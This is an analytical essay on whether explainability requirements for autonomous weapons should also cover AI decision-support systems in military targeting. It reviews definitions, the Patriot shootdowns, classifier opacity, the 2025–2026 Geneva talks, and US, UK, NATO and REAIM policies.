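# Do explainability requirements for autonomous weapons extend to military AI that only supports human decisions?

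## How do autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ, and what does it mean to explain an AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in targeting in two main ways. Autonomous weapons find and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. Decision-support systems sort through intelligence, propose a target or a course of action, and leave the decision to a person. Governments, lawyers and ethicists have argued for years about autonomous weapons, and one of their worries is that nobody may be able to explain why such a weapon struck a particular target. Explainability is the degree to which people can account for a system's outputs in terms they can understand and use. Whether explainability requirements should also cover decision-support systems depends partly on how much those systems differ from autonomous weapons.

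Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can be very similar, and can even use the same image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label with a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.85". Engineers could install the classifier in a missile that flies to an area, scans the ground and dives at the first object to score above a threshold. They could also install it in a command post, where it draws a box around the vehicle on a screen and an officer decides whether to call in artillery. If the program mistakes a tractor for a tank, it will do so in both places. The missile will attack the tractor automatically, while the artillery will attack it only if the officer believes the label and acts on it.

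The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes a similar missile, the anti-tank Cheongeom. Its algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images and can reportedly lock on to fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many frames would make roughly four to nine hours of footage at the frame rates of cinema or computer games, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people inside a vehicle. The comparison is rough, because a classifier learns more from well-chosen stills than from consecutive film frames, and they acknowledge that the developers probably chose the images carefully. It still gives a sense of how little of the world the training data may cover.

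Most of this debate uses the definitions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person may watch the weapon and hold a veto, but it can operate without that person. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group that negotiates on these weapons in Geneva, uses nearly the same words, describing a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

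A decision-support system is a computerised tool that gives people information to help them decide. It may describe a situation, predict what will happen, recommend an action, or do all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its observations on the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. A simple system might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a more ambitious one might give 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommend a strike with long-range artillery. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that calling these systems "support" assumes they help, when they can also weaken the user's judgement.

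### Where each works in the targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases. In practice, the phases overlap, and the process can return to earlier ones.

Commanders first set the goals of the effort. AI that meaningfully helps with this mostly does not exist yet, though wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Much of the reported use of decision support is at this stage, especially in target nomination, which means proposing a person or object as a target before anyone has approved an attack. Software might flag a man because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Other tools suggest a munition or estimate harm to nearby civilians.

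The third phase is mission execution, in which forces find the target and attack it. An autonomous weapon operates only in this phase. Decision-support systems are also used here, for instance to track a target's location. During the assessment that follows, software can help analysts judge the damage.

An autonomous weapon has the narrower task, but it carries out the attack. People decide beforehand, in general terms, what to attack (for example, tanks in a certain valley before noon), and the weapon selects the specific target. With decision support, a person decides on the specific target, but software may have shaped what that person sees at several points in the process. For example, a program may put a name on a list in the second phase, and a crew in the third may receive it as an approved target with nothing to show where it came from.

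### One machine, two modes

Patriot, an American air-defence system in service since 1984, can operate as either an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, depending on its mode. In both modes the radar detects and classifies the object and a crew sits at the console, but the modes differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The semi-automatic mode will not fire unless the operator authorises the engagement, while the automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it.

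People can lose track of whether a system is supporting their decisions or acting on its own. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Before the second incident, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, can have the same effect.

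According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert group's closing session in 2026, the chair explained that the working characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Read literally, that would seem to keep Patriot among the autonomous weapons even when a person approves every shot. Blanchard and Bruun instead classify a system by its configuration, rules of engagement and command, so the same battery changes category when someone switches its mode. Their view is more useful for questions about explanation, because the mode in use determines whether there is anyone to receive an explanation before the missile is launched.

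### Why some systems are opaque

Older military software mostly follows rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. If the aircraft has enough fuel for two hours and flies at 800 kilometres an hour, its range is 1,600 kilometres, and anyone can check the calculation.

A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from labeled examples instead of having engineers write it. Engineers label pictures "tank" or "truck", then run a program that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match theirs. There may be millions of weights. To classify a new picture, the program multiplies the picture's brightness values by weights, adds up the results, and passes them through many more layers of similar calculations to produce a score for each label. Engineers can read every weight,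 but no single weight represents a feature such as a turret or gun barrel.

The ICRC contrasts rule-based systems, which always give the same output for the same input, with learned systems, which work on probability. This is a little misleading, since a classifier whose weights are fixed will normally give the same picture the same score every time. But its rule was learned from data and exists only as weights, so nobody can put it into words and check it. Engineers who have the weights can often compute a small change to a picture that makes the classifier label a tank as a truck, but they cannot work out that change from a rule they understand.

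Such a system is usually called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the code is simply too large and complex for a person to work through, and sometimes the learning method itself makes the system opaque. Systems built on hand-written rules are usually transparent, but they can also become too large to follow. Decision-support systems date back to the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which are no easier to follow when they have enough branches.

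A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. Wood observes that most autonomous weapons now in use contain little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Close-in guns that defend against missiles rely mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects. Some people even count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomy and opacity are therefore separate properties, and every combination of them occurs.

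| | People can follow its workings | People cannot follow its workings |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks without further human intervention** | Missile that homes in on radar emissions | Missile with a learned image classifier |
| **Advises a person who decides** | Aircraft-range calculator | The same classifier on an officer's screen |

A demand for explainability makes a practical difference only in the right-hand column. The left-hand column meets it without effort.

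### Explainable, predictable, reliable, traceable

Discussions of military AI often conflate four properties, although a system can easily have one without another. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats several of them as dimensions of a single property.

Predictability is the degree to which users can tell in advance how a system will behave in given conditions, whether or not they know why. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) says that AI should do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons. An army dog meets only the first demand, since its handler knows how it will react without fully understanding what goes on in its head. Wood uses combat animals as a model for working with opaque machines. Holland Michel also describes a drone that maps a network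 of tunnels. It may be thoroughly tested and very dependable, yet nobody can list its movements beforehand, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier sent on the same mission, and that the useful question is whether one can predict the behaviour *given* a situation. That seems right, but prediction remains difficult because a learned system may meet situations that no tester thought of.

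A system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. It can pass its tests even if no one can explain it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, worries that a program could reach right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, a program trained to recognise tanks may have learned to recognise snow instead if every tank in its training pictures stood on snow.

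The environment in that definition also matters, because a system that is reliable against missiles can still endanger friendly aircraft in crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot in 2003 engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot also shot down two of its own side's aircraft, in a sky with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

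Traceability means having records that let people later reconstruct how a system produced an output and what they did with it. Engineers wrote Patriot's engagement logic, so in principle somebody could explain it, but the Defense Science Board reported that there was often too little data on the shootdowns to determine their exact causes. A modern classifier, by contrast, may log every picture, score and click without anyone being able to tell why the score was high.

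### The rules of war in brief

Most of the reasons for wanting military AI to be explainable come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. *Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and decide on attacks to take feasible steps to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. According to the ICRC, this includes assessing information from all available sources.

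These duties fall on people and apply to every attack. A *weapons review* comes earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only parties to the Protocol, and lawyers dispute how far it covers software that merely advises.

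### Who needs what explained

An explanation is always for someone, and the people around a targeting system need different things from it.

An *engineer* needs to know what inside the program produced an output, meaning which features of the picture raised the score and which training examples taught the program to respond to them. That information lets the engineer repair the program. Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly in design and troubleshooting.

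An *operator* has one output on a screen and perhaps very little time, so it helps to know when to distrust that output. Wood argues that training and long familiarity with a particular machine can teach this without any account of its inner workings, and that an explanation detailed enough to expose a hidden flaw might require soldiers to train as computer scientists as well. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge outputs, with some grasp of the assumptions and uncertainties behind them and the chance to check them against another source. Both want operators to know a system's limits, but they disagree about how much an operator must understand of the reasoning behind a given recommendation.

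Wood also points out that when a weapon operates without human oversight, an explanation has no value during the mission because nobody is there to read it. With decision support, someone is always there to read an explanation when the decision is made, though they may not be able to make good use of it.

A *commander* decides whether to use the system in an operation, and within what limits. This requires a general account of the system's test conditions, its error rate and the situations in which it should stay switched off. Commanders get much of this information from others. Boothby thinks they may assume that equipment issued by their state complies with the law, as long as they follow the restrictions in the weapons review and the instructions for use. That leaves testers and reviewers with the difficult task of judging how far to trust an opaque system. A commander who weighs proportionality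 also needs a more specific explanation of what the software's estimate of civilians near the target is based on.

An *investigator* reconstructing an event first needs records of the data that came in, the output, and what the operator saw and did, and then needs the reasons for the output. Boothby thinks AI errors are harder to investigate than human ones, because investigators can usually identify and understand a human error but may not find out in time, or ever, what went wrong in an AI process. Judgments about human decisions can still be contentious. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

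## Which rules ask for explainability, and which systems do they cover?

No treaty in force on the conduct of war mentions explainability. States wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 and the first two Additional Protocols in 1977, decades before armies used machine learning to find targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the ICRC's lawyers, notes that international humanitarian law does not even mention autonomous weapons explicitly, apart from landmines.

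The law applies whatever technology an army uses, so its general duties may still require an explanation. For example, an officer who has to verify a target may need to know why the software selected it. But the rules don't mention explainability, so lawyers have to infer such a requirement, and other lawyers can disagree. During the last round of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

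Legislators have written binding transparency rules for civilian AI. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must design them so that a person can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias. These duties will apply to AI that a bank uses to score loan applicants, but not to a program that nominates people for attack, because the Act exempts AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If the police used such a program for their own work, the exemption would no longer apply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, also excludes national defence.

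Demands for explainability in military AI appear in drafts for a future agreement, the internal policies of armed forces, and political pledges between governments.

### Which systems the Geneva talks cover

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. States can extend it by adding protocols on particular weapons, as they did to ban blinding lasers. A new protocol would bind the states that joined it. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can remove wording that nearly all the others support.

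The expert group worked on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, and its texts define these weapons in a way that excludes decision support. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 covers only systems that can engage targets themselves. Software that only proposes targets to an officer therefore falls outside the definition, even if the officer approves every proposal.

On the last evening of the talks, in September 2026, the chair clarified which weapons count as autonomous, according to the United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if it chooses what to strike within a category of targets, such as tanks. It apparently does not count if it attacks only a specific group, such as one particular formation, that the people planning the attack have determined themselves. He did not say whether this still holds if software suggested the formation and the planners simply accepted the suggestion.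 On a natural reading, the planners have still determined the target, so the text would cover neither the weapon nor the software.

In 2021, the ICRC, which takes part in the talks as an observer, said states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has kept asking for this ban, and in the later edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* it applies the test to a weapon's "functioning and effects".

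The addition of "functioning" could affect which weapons are covered. If thorough tests show that a missile with a learned classifier hits tanks and leaves tractors alone, its effects are fairly predictable, even though nobody can explain how it functions. It is unclear whether the ICRC would ban this missile. It calls the weapons it wants to prohibit "unpredictable", and its example of an opaque weapon is one whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation. This suggests that it is more concerned about unpredictable behavior than about opacity itself.

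Both editions expressly exclude decision-support systems. The ICRC addresses these systems in a submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI and in the observations described earlier, where it wants users to be able to understand and challenge the software's recommendations. But its proposed ban on weapons that people cannot explain concerns autonomous weapons.

### How explainability left the Geneva text

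The December 2025 draft contained none of the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability", but it had weaker provisions on understanding. Under the draft, states should ensure, through testing and training, that the people in charge of a weapon understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias. Requiring an understandable interface is much weaker than requiring an explainable system, because an operator may find a screen easy to use and still not know why the classifier gave a vehicle a high score.

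Some delegations complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted all four terms back, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

The chair's draft report of July 2026 restored all four as requirements for the operation and functioning of these weapons. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presented the requirements as a way to implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, together with a separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. On this view, the paragraph mostly made explicit what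 the law already implied.

At the group's last meeting, which began on 31 August, much of the argument over this paragraph was about how much predictability or explainability to require. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard a weapon would have to meet, and it supported putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" back into the sentence. Australia wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Mexico considered the terms essential for human control and accountability. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want them, but did not mention explainability.

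The United Kingdom proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. It would have dropped "traceable", which it took to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output can be reconstructed, because it thought this was close to explainability. That reasoning seems hasty, since a system can be traceable without being explainable. The British wording is otherwise attractive because it specifies who should receive the explanation. It would suit decision support especially well, since an officer can read the explanation before the attack, but the proposal covered only autonomous weapons.

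The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September, without the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other losses, including the references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

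At the same meeting, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. An army could meet much of that requirement through testing, without anyone knowing how the weapon arrives at its outputs.

Turkey agreed to the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. The Turkish delegate added that nobody should read it as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Turkey's reading matters for any later attempt to restore explainability, because outside experts who want to know why a classifier mistakes tractors for tanks would probably start with its training images.

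### What the Review Conference decided

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 would open formal negotiations. In resolution *A/RES/80/57*, the UN General Assembly had called on the convention's members to work towards completing the group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating at the start of the March 2026 session and more than 70 by the end of the week. Human Rights Watch reported that the number had reached 76 by September, including a majority of the convention's members (70).

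A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise, which Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) describes. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal nature. It could become a binding protocol, but members have not committed to one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

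The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also reminded governments that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. The experts could still put explainability back into the text during the next two years, but the requirement would cover only autonomous weapons unless states also widened the scope of the talks.

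### What armed forces require of themselves

Some armed forces have their own rules that go further. These are internal policies that bind their staff, but the ministries that wrote them can change them, and other states cannot enforce them.

The US Department of Defense governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that a weapon's interface be easy for trained operators to understand, and that any AI in the weapon be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. It covers "semi-autonomous" weapons as well as autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, but it may engage only targets that the operator has selected.

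Some decision support therefore falls under the directive because it is part of a weapon. The directive applies to the classifier from the earlier example if it marks vehicles on the gunner's sight, but probably not if it runs on a separate computer where intelligence staff compile a target list.

The department's ethical principles, adopted in 2020, partly fill that gap because they apply to AI in both combat and non-combat functions. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how to operate it. It also requires the methods, data sources and documentation to be transparent and auditable. This helps an officer less than an engineer, because knowing how a company trained a classifier does not explain why the classifier gave a particular vehicle a score of 0.85.

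British policy comes closer to addressing the officer's problem. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets out how to put the ministry's AI principles into practice. One principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI-enabled systems *and their outputs*, and that designers build in ways of achieving this. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers both a missile's classifier and a planning tool. But the word "appropriately" leaves much to each project team's judgement, and the ministry has acknowledged that complete transparency about how every system works is not practicable.

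NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "Explainability and Traceability" among its six principles of responsible use. The allies agree to make AI applications appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review procedures at NATO or national level. The principle covers AI applications in general, with no exception for those that only advise. It is a political commitment, and each ally largely decides for itself how much understanding is appropriate.

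### What governments have promised one another

The clearest reference to decision support is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. The endorsing states accept that their defence personnel should be able to inspect and audit a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. They also accept that anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, needs enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and its transparency provisions mainly concern how developers build a system, so an army could follow all of them and still use a system that gives officers recommendations without reasons.

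About 60 states endorsed a more direct demand in 2024 at the Seoul summit, part of the REAIM series on responsible military AI. Under the summit's Blueprint for Action, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI, and work on explainability needs to continue. This applies to individual outputs, both from weapons and from systems that only support human decisions. Including "trust" is a little awkward, because officers who trust an output may be less inclined to check it.

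Support for the summits has since weakened. At the next one, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

The UN General Assembly deals with military AI separately from autonomous weapons. In resolution 79/239, from December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include decision support. The resolution is not binding and sets no standard for explainability. A follow-up a year later provided for informal exchanges between states instead of negotiations.

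### Broad principles and narrow negotiations

Several explainability principles already cover decision-support systems, but none binds states under international law. The negotiations that might lead to binding rules concern only autonomous weapons, and their latest text no longer mentions explainability. So no established legal requirement for autonomous weapons exists to extend to decision support, and the written rules treat opaque systems of both kinds in much the same way.

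This is partly an accident of how the subject developed. Governments gave the Geneva group a mandate for lethal autonomous weapons, and it kept to that while armed forces adopted AI for many other purposes. Defence ministries wrote their principles for everything they might buy, from payroll software to missiles. Governments can also agree to broad coverage more easily when the demand is mild. A ministry can promise "appropriate" understanding of all its AI because it will decide what is appropriate, whereas under a treaty other states could judge.

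Suppose a British officer using the tank classifier wants to know why it labelled a vehicle a tank. JSP 936, the NATO principle and the Seoul Blueprint all support the request. If the software cannot provide an explanation and the officer approves the strike anyway, the officer's superiors may object that the project team neglected ministry policy. To object, the vehicle's owner or another government would have to rely on the general law of war, which does not mention explanations.

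| Instrument | What it demands | Legal force | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties on the conduct of war | Nothing explicit on explainability | Binding on their parties | Covered by general duties | Covered by general duties |
| EU AI Act | Outputs that users can interpret; human oversight of high-risk systems | Binding law | Exempt if exclusively military | Exempt if exclusively military |
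| Geneva draft, July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | None; superseded | Yes | No |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Understanding of use and anticipated effects | None in itself; a basis for further talks | Yes | No |
| ICRC position | Ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Proposal | Yes | No; separate recommendations |
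| US Directive 3000.09 | Interfaces that trained operators readily understand | Internal policy | Yes | Only as part of a weapon |
| US AI ethical principles | Appropriate understanding; auditable methods and data | Internal policy | Yes | Yes |
| UK JSP 936 | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | Internal policy | Yes | Yes |
| NATO principles | Appropriately understandable and transparent applications | Political commitment | Yes | Yes |
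| Political Declaration | Transparent, auditable development; trained users | Political commitment | Yes | Yes, expressly |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Personnel able to understand, explain and trace outputs | Political commitment | Yes | Yes |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | No standard for explainability | Recommendation | Not its focus | Yes |

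## Why would anyone require an autonomous weapon to be explainable?

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions explainability, so anyone who wants to require it has to argue from ethics or from legal duties that armies already have. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) make the legal argument in detail in *Algorithmic fog of war*. They think military needs push designers towards AI that people cannot understand, and that a fully opaque weapon could break the law even though no rule forbids opacity.

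Their article covers physical weapons. They explicitly exclude cyberweapons and digital systems that support or replace tactical decisions, so they do not discuss officers who see a classifier's output on a screen.

### How useful weapons become opaque

Armies want autonomy partly for speed, because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. They also want weapons that keep working without a communication link. An enemy can jam the link to a remotely controlled drone, and signals may not reach a vehicle underground or underwater.

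A weapon that has to operate without its operators' help will often be in a difficult environment. Kwik and Van Engers take some measures of difficulty from a standard AI textbook: how much of its surroundings a machine can observe, how many other people and machines are present and whose side they are on, and whether the scene changes while the machine is computing. A city at war is difficult in all these ways, and some of the people in it are trying to deceive the weapon. By contrast, Israel used its Guardium ground vehicle autonomously only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and changed little.

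Programmers cannot write a rule for everything that might happen in a city, and often they cannot get the rules from people who do the job well. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how, and a soldier may correctly sense that a man approaching a checkpoint is dangerous without being able to list the signs. Machine learning avoids both problems, but it produces a system whose workings nobody can follow.

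Such a weapon becomes even harder to predict if its designers let it keep learning in the field so that it adapts to the enemy, or add some randomness so that the enemy cannot learn its patterns.

The pressure to use opaque systems depends on the task. A missile that homes in on radar emissions can follow simple rules even over a crowded city, because it only has to detect one kind of signal. The pressure is greatest when a weapon has to recognise things by how they look or behave.

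Opacity also comes in degrees. Engineers can roughly rank which inputs mattered most in some learned systems, but cannot do even that in others. A weapon may combine several programs that engineers understand separately but not together. These differences matter because Kwik and Van Engers' strongest conclusion applies only to weapons that are *fully* opaque.

### Where opacity gets in the way of the law

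People are less able to foresee what an opaque weapon will do or to explain what it did. Kwik and Van Engers trace these effects through development, deployment and the aftermath of an attack.

A state developing an autonomous weapon has to make sure it is not indiscriminate by nature. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb, as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets there. Testers can measure that fault by firing rockets and checking how far they land from the aim point. A classifier's errors are harder to measure because they depend on what is in the picture, and nobody can test every picture. Kwik and Van Engers compare an explanation to the working that students show in an exam, which lets the examiner see whether they understood the problem.

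They accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But they endorse a strict test, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. They don't say how small that possibility must be, and urge governments to consider setting a figure.

Before an attack, a commander must forecast its effects to judge whether it is proportionate. A reasonable forecast that turns out wrong is not unlawful, but it must take account of the available information, including what is known about the weapon. For example, a commander who sends a tank-hunting missile into a town needs some idea of how it behaves when the streets are full of lorries, or when the enemy disguises its tanks.

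Kwik and Van Engers want the commander to have a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, and to get it from the people who tested the weapon. They do not want the commander to study the algorithm, which they concede would probably be unreasonable to demand in the field, where lives are at stake and no expert may be available. They blame the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly on the crews not knowing the system's weaknesses, because the designers had not looked hard enough for them.

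After an unlawful attack, a state must keep it from happening again and prosecute the most serious violations. To prevent another attack like it, investigators have to find the cause, which is urgent if hundreds of other missiles carry the same software. They may have little evidence, because a missile usually destroys itself when it hits its target.

Prosecutors have to show what the accused knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for instance, requires knowledge that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who had no idea how an opaque weapon might fail can truthfully deny knowing this. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem with the American case of Coscia, a trader whose software placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court found that he intended the manipulation, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that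 would do it. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had arrived at the same tactic by itself, the prosecution would have had much less evidence of intent.

Unexplained failures also make it hard to establish causation. If a gust of wind carries a missile into a block of flats, the person who launched it has still caused the deaths, because wind is foreseeable. But if nobody knows why a weapon's classifier failed, it is hard to say whether anyone should have foreseen the failure, and therefore whether the person who launched the weapon caused the resulting deaths.

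Kwik and Van Engers state their conclusion in a strong and a cautious version. In their introduction and last sentence, they treat fully opaque AI as incompatible with the law. Elsewhere they claim only that its use could violate the law, or that one could argue this. The cautious version is better supported. Few weapons would be completely opaque, since testers can always change the picture and see how the score changes. Kwik and Van Engers also cite, with apparent approval, the view that a commander who knows how inputs affect behaviour could probably make informed decisions. That knowledge is close to what this debate calls predictability. Their argument therefore supports explainability in the stronger sense (an account of *why* the weapon does what it does) mainly for testers and investigators.

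### Answering for a killing

Liz O'Sullivan, who left a technology company in protest at its military work, gave an ethical reason for the same demand. She wrote that having no answer to the question "Why did you kill that person" is morally, legally and practically unacceptable. Kovite (2019) quotes her in *I, Black Box* before arguing against the assumption behind such demands.

A superior or a court may put O'Sullivan's question to the commander who launched the weapon. Someone who takes responsibility for a death should be able to give a reason for it. "The score was above 0.85" is a poor reason compared with "he was loading a mortar," which others can examine and dispute.

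The people harmed by an attack may also ask for an explanation. Suppose the missile from the earlier example misclassifies a tractor as a tank and kills the farmer. His family may want to know whether the army made an understandable mistake, was careless, or meant to kill him. Without an account of what happened, they cannot judge whether to forgive the army or seek redress. The army seems to owe them that explanation even if no court would convict anyone.

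Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, had a more radical objection that is easily confused with these reasons. He objected to autonomy itself, whether or not the weapon is opaque, because he held that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force. Explainability would not meet that demand. Engineers can completely explain a radar-homing missile, for example, but nobody decides afresh whether to kill the radar crew it hits.

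Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that these weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so people, not the weapons, decide to kill. Heller thinks this is true even if nobody could foresee what the weapon would do. He may be right about who is responsible. But it is troubling if people decide to kill according to a rule they cannot state, and with a learned classifier they usually can't state it. Even if they accepted full responsibility for the farmer's death, they might be unable to tell his family why it happened.

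### Is it enough to predict what a weapon will do?

Wood doubts that soldiers need explainable weapons, partly because most autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. That point has become less important since he made it in 2024, as manufacturers add AI to munitions. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that is meant to keep a drone on a moving target after jamming has cut its link to the operator. They still expect the main problems with such weapons to be unreliability, unpredictability and mistaken targets.

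Wood also argues that opacity is sometimes harmless. In trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI pilots reliably outperformed human ones in several aspects of simulated dogfighting. Their workings are almost certainly opaque, but hitting the wrong target is much less likely in a dogfight than on a street.

Wood's main claim is that soldiers can use the remaining weapons responsibly if they can predict when each will work and when it won't, even if they don't know why. For example, he can tell from his dog Buddy's sniffing whether Buddy is exploring or has found food. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs sniff but be worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood wants soldiers to get to know their machines in the same way.

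Nobody can read an explanation while a weapon operates unsupervised. Wood thinks explanations before launch don't help much either, because the weapon has not yet encountered its targets. At best, it could list things that might affect its decisions, such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list short enough to use would leave out things that might turn out to matter. He therefore thinks explanations mainly help engineers, and he warns that they may give soldiers false confidence.

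Wood's view of the duties before an attack is closer to Kwik and Van Engers's than it first appears. Both want engineers to do most of the explaining in the laboratory and the commander to have sound expectations of the weapon. They disagree about whether anyone can have sound expectations of an opaque weapon.

Extensive testing can provide some evidence that a weapon is reliable. But suppose a weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank once in every hundred encounters. The chance that it passes 300 independent trials without an error is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can reduce that risk by running more trials, but the result still applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the classifier has learned to recognise snow instead of tanks, more trials on snow will not reveal the fault. An engineer who could see that the classifier's score depended on the white ground might find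 it with only a few pictures.

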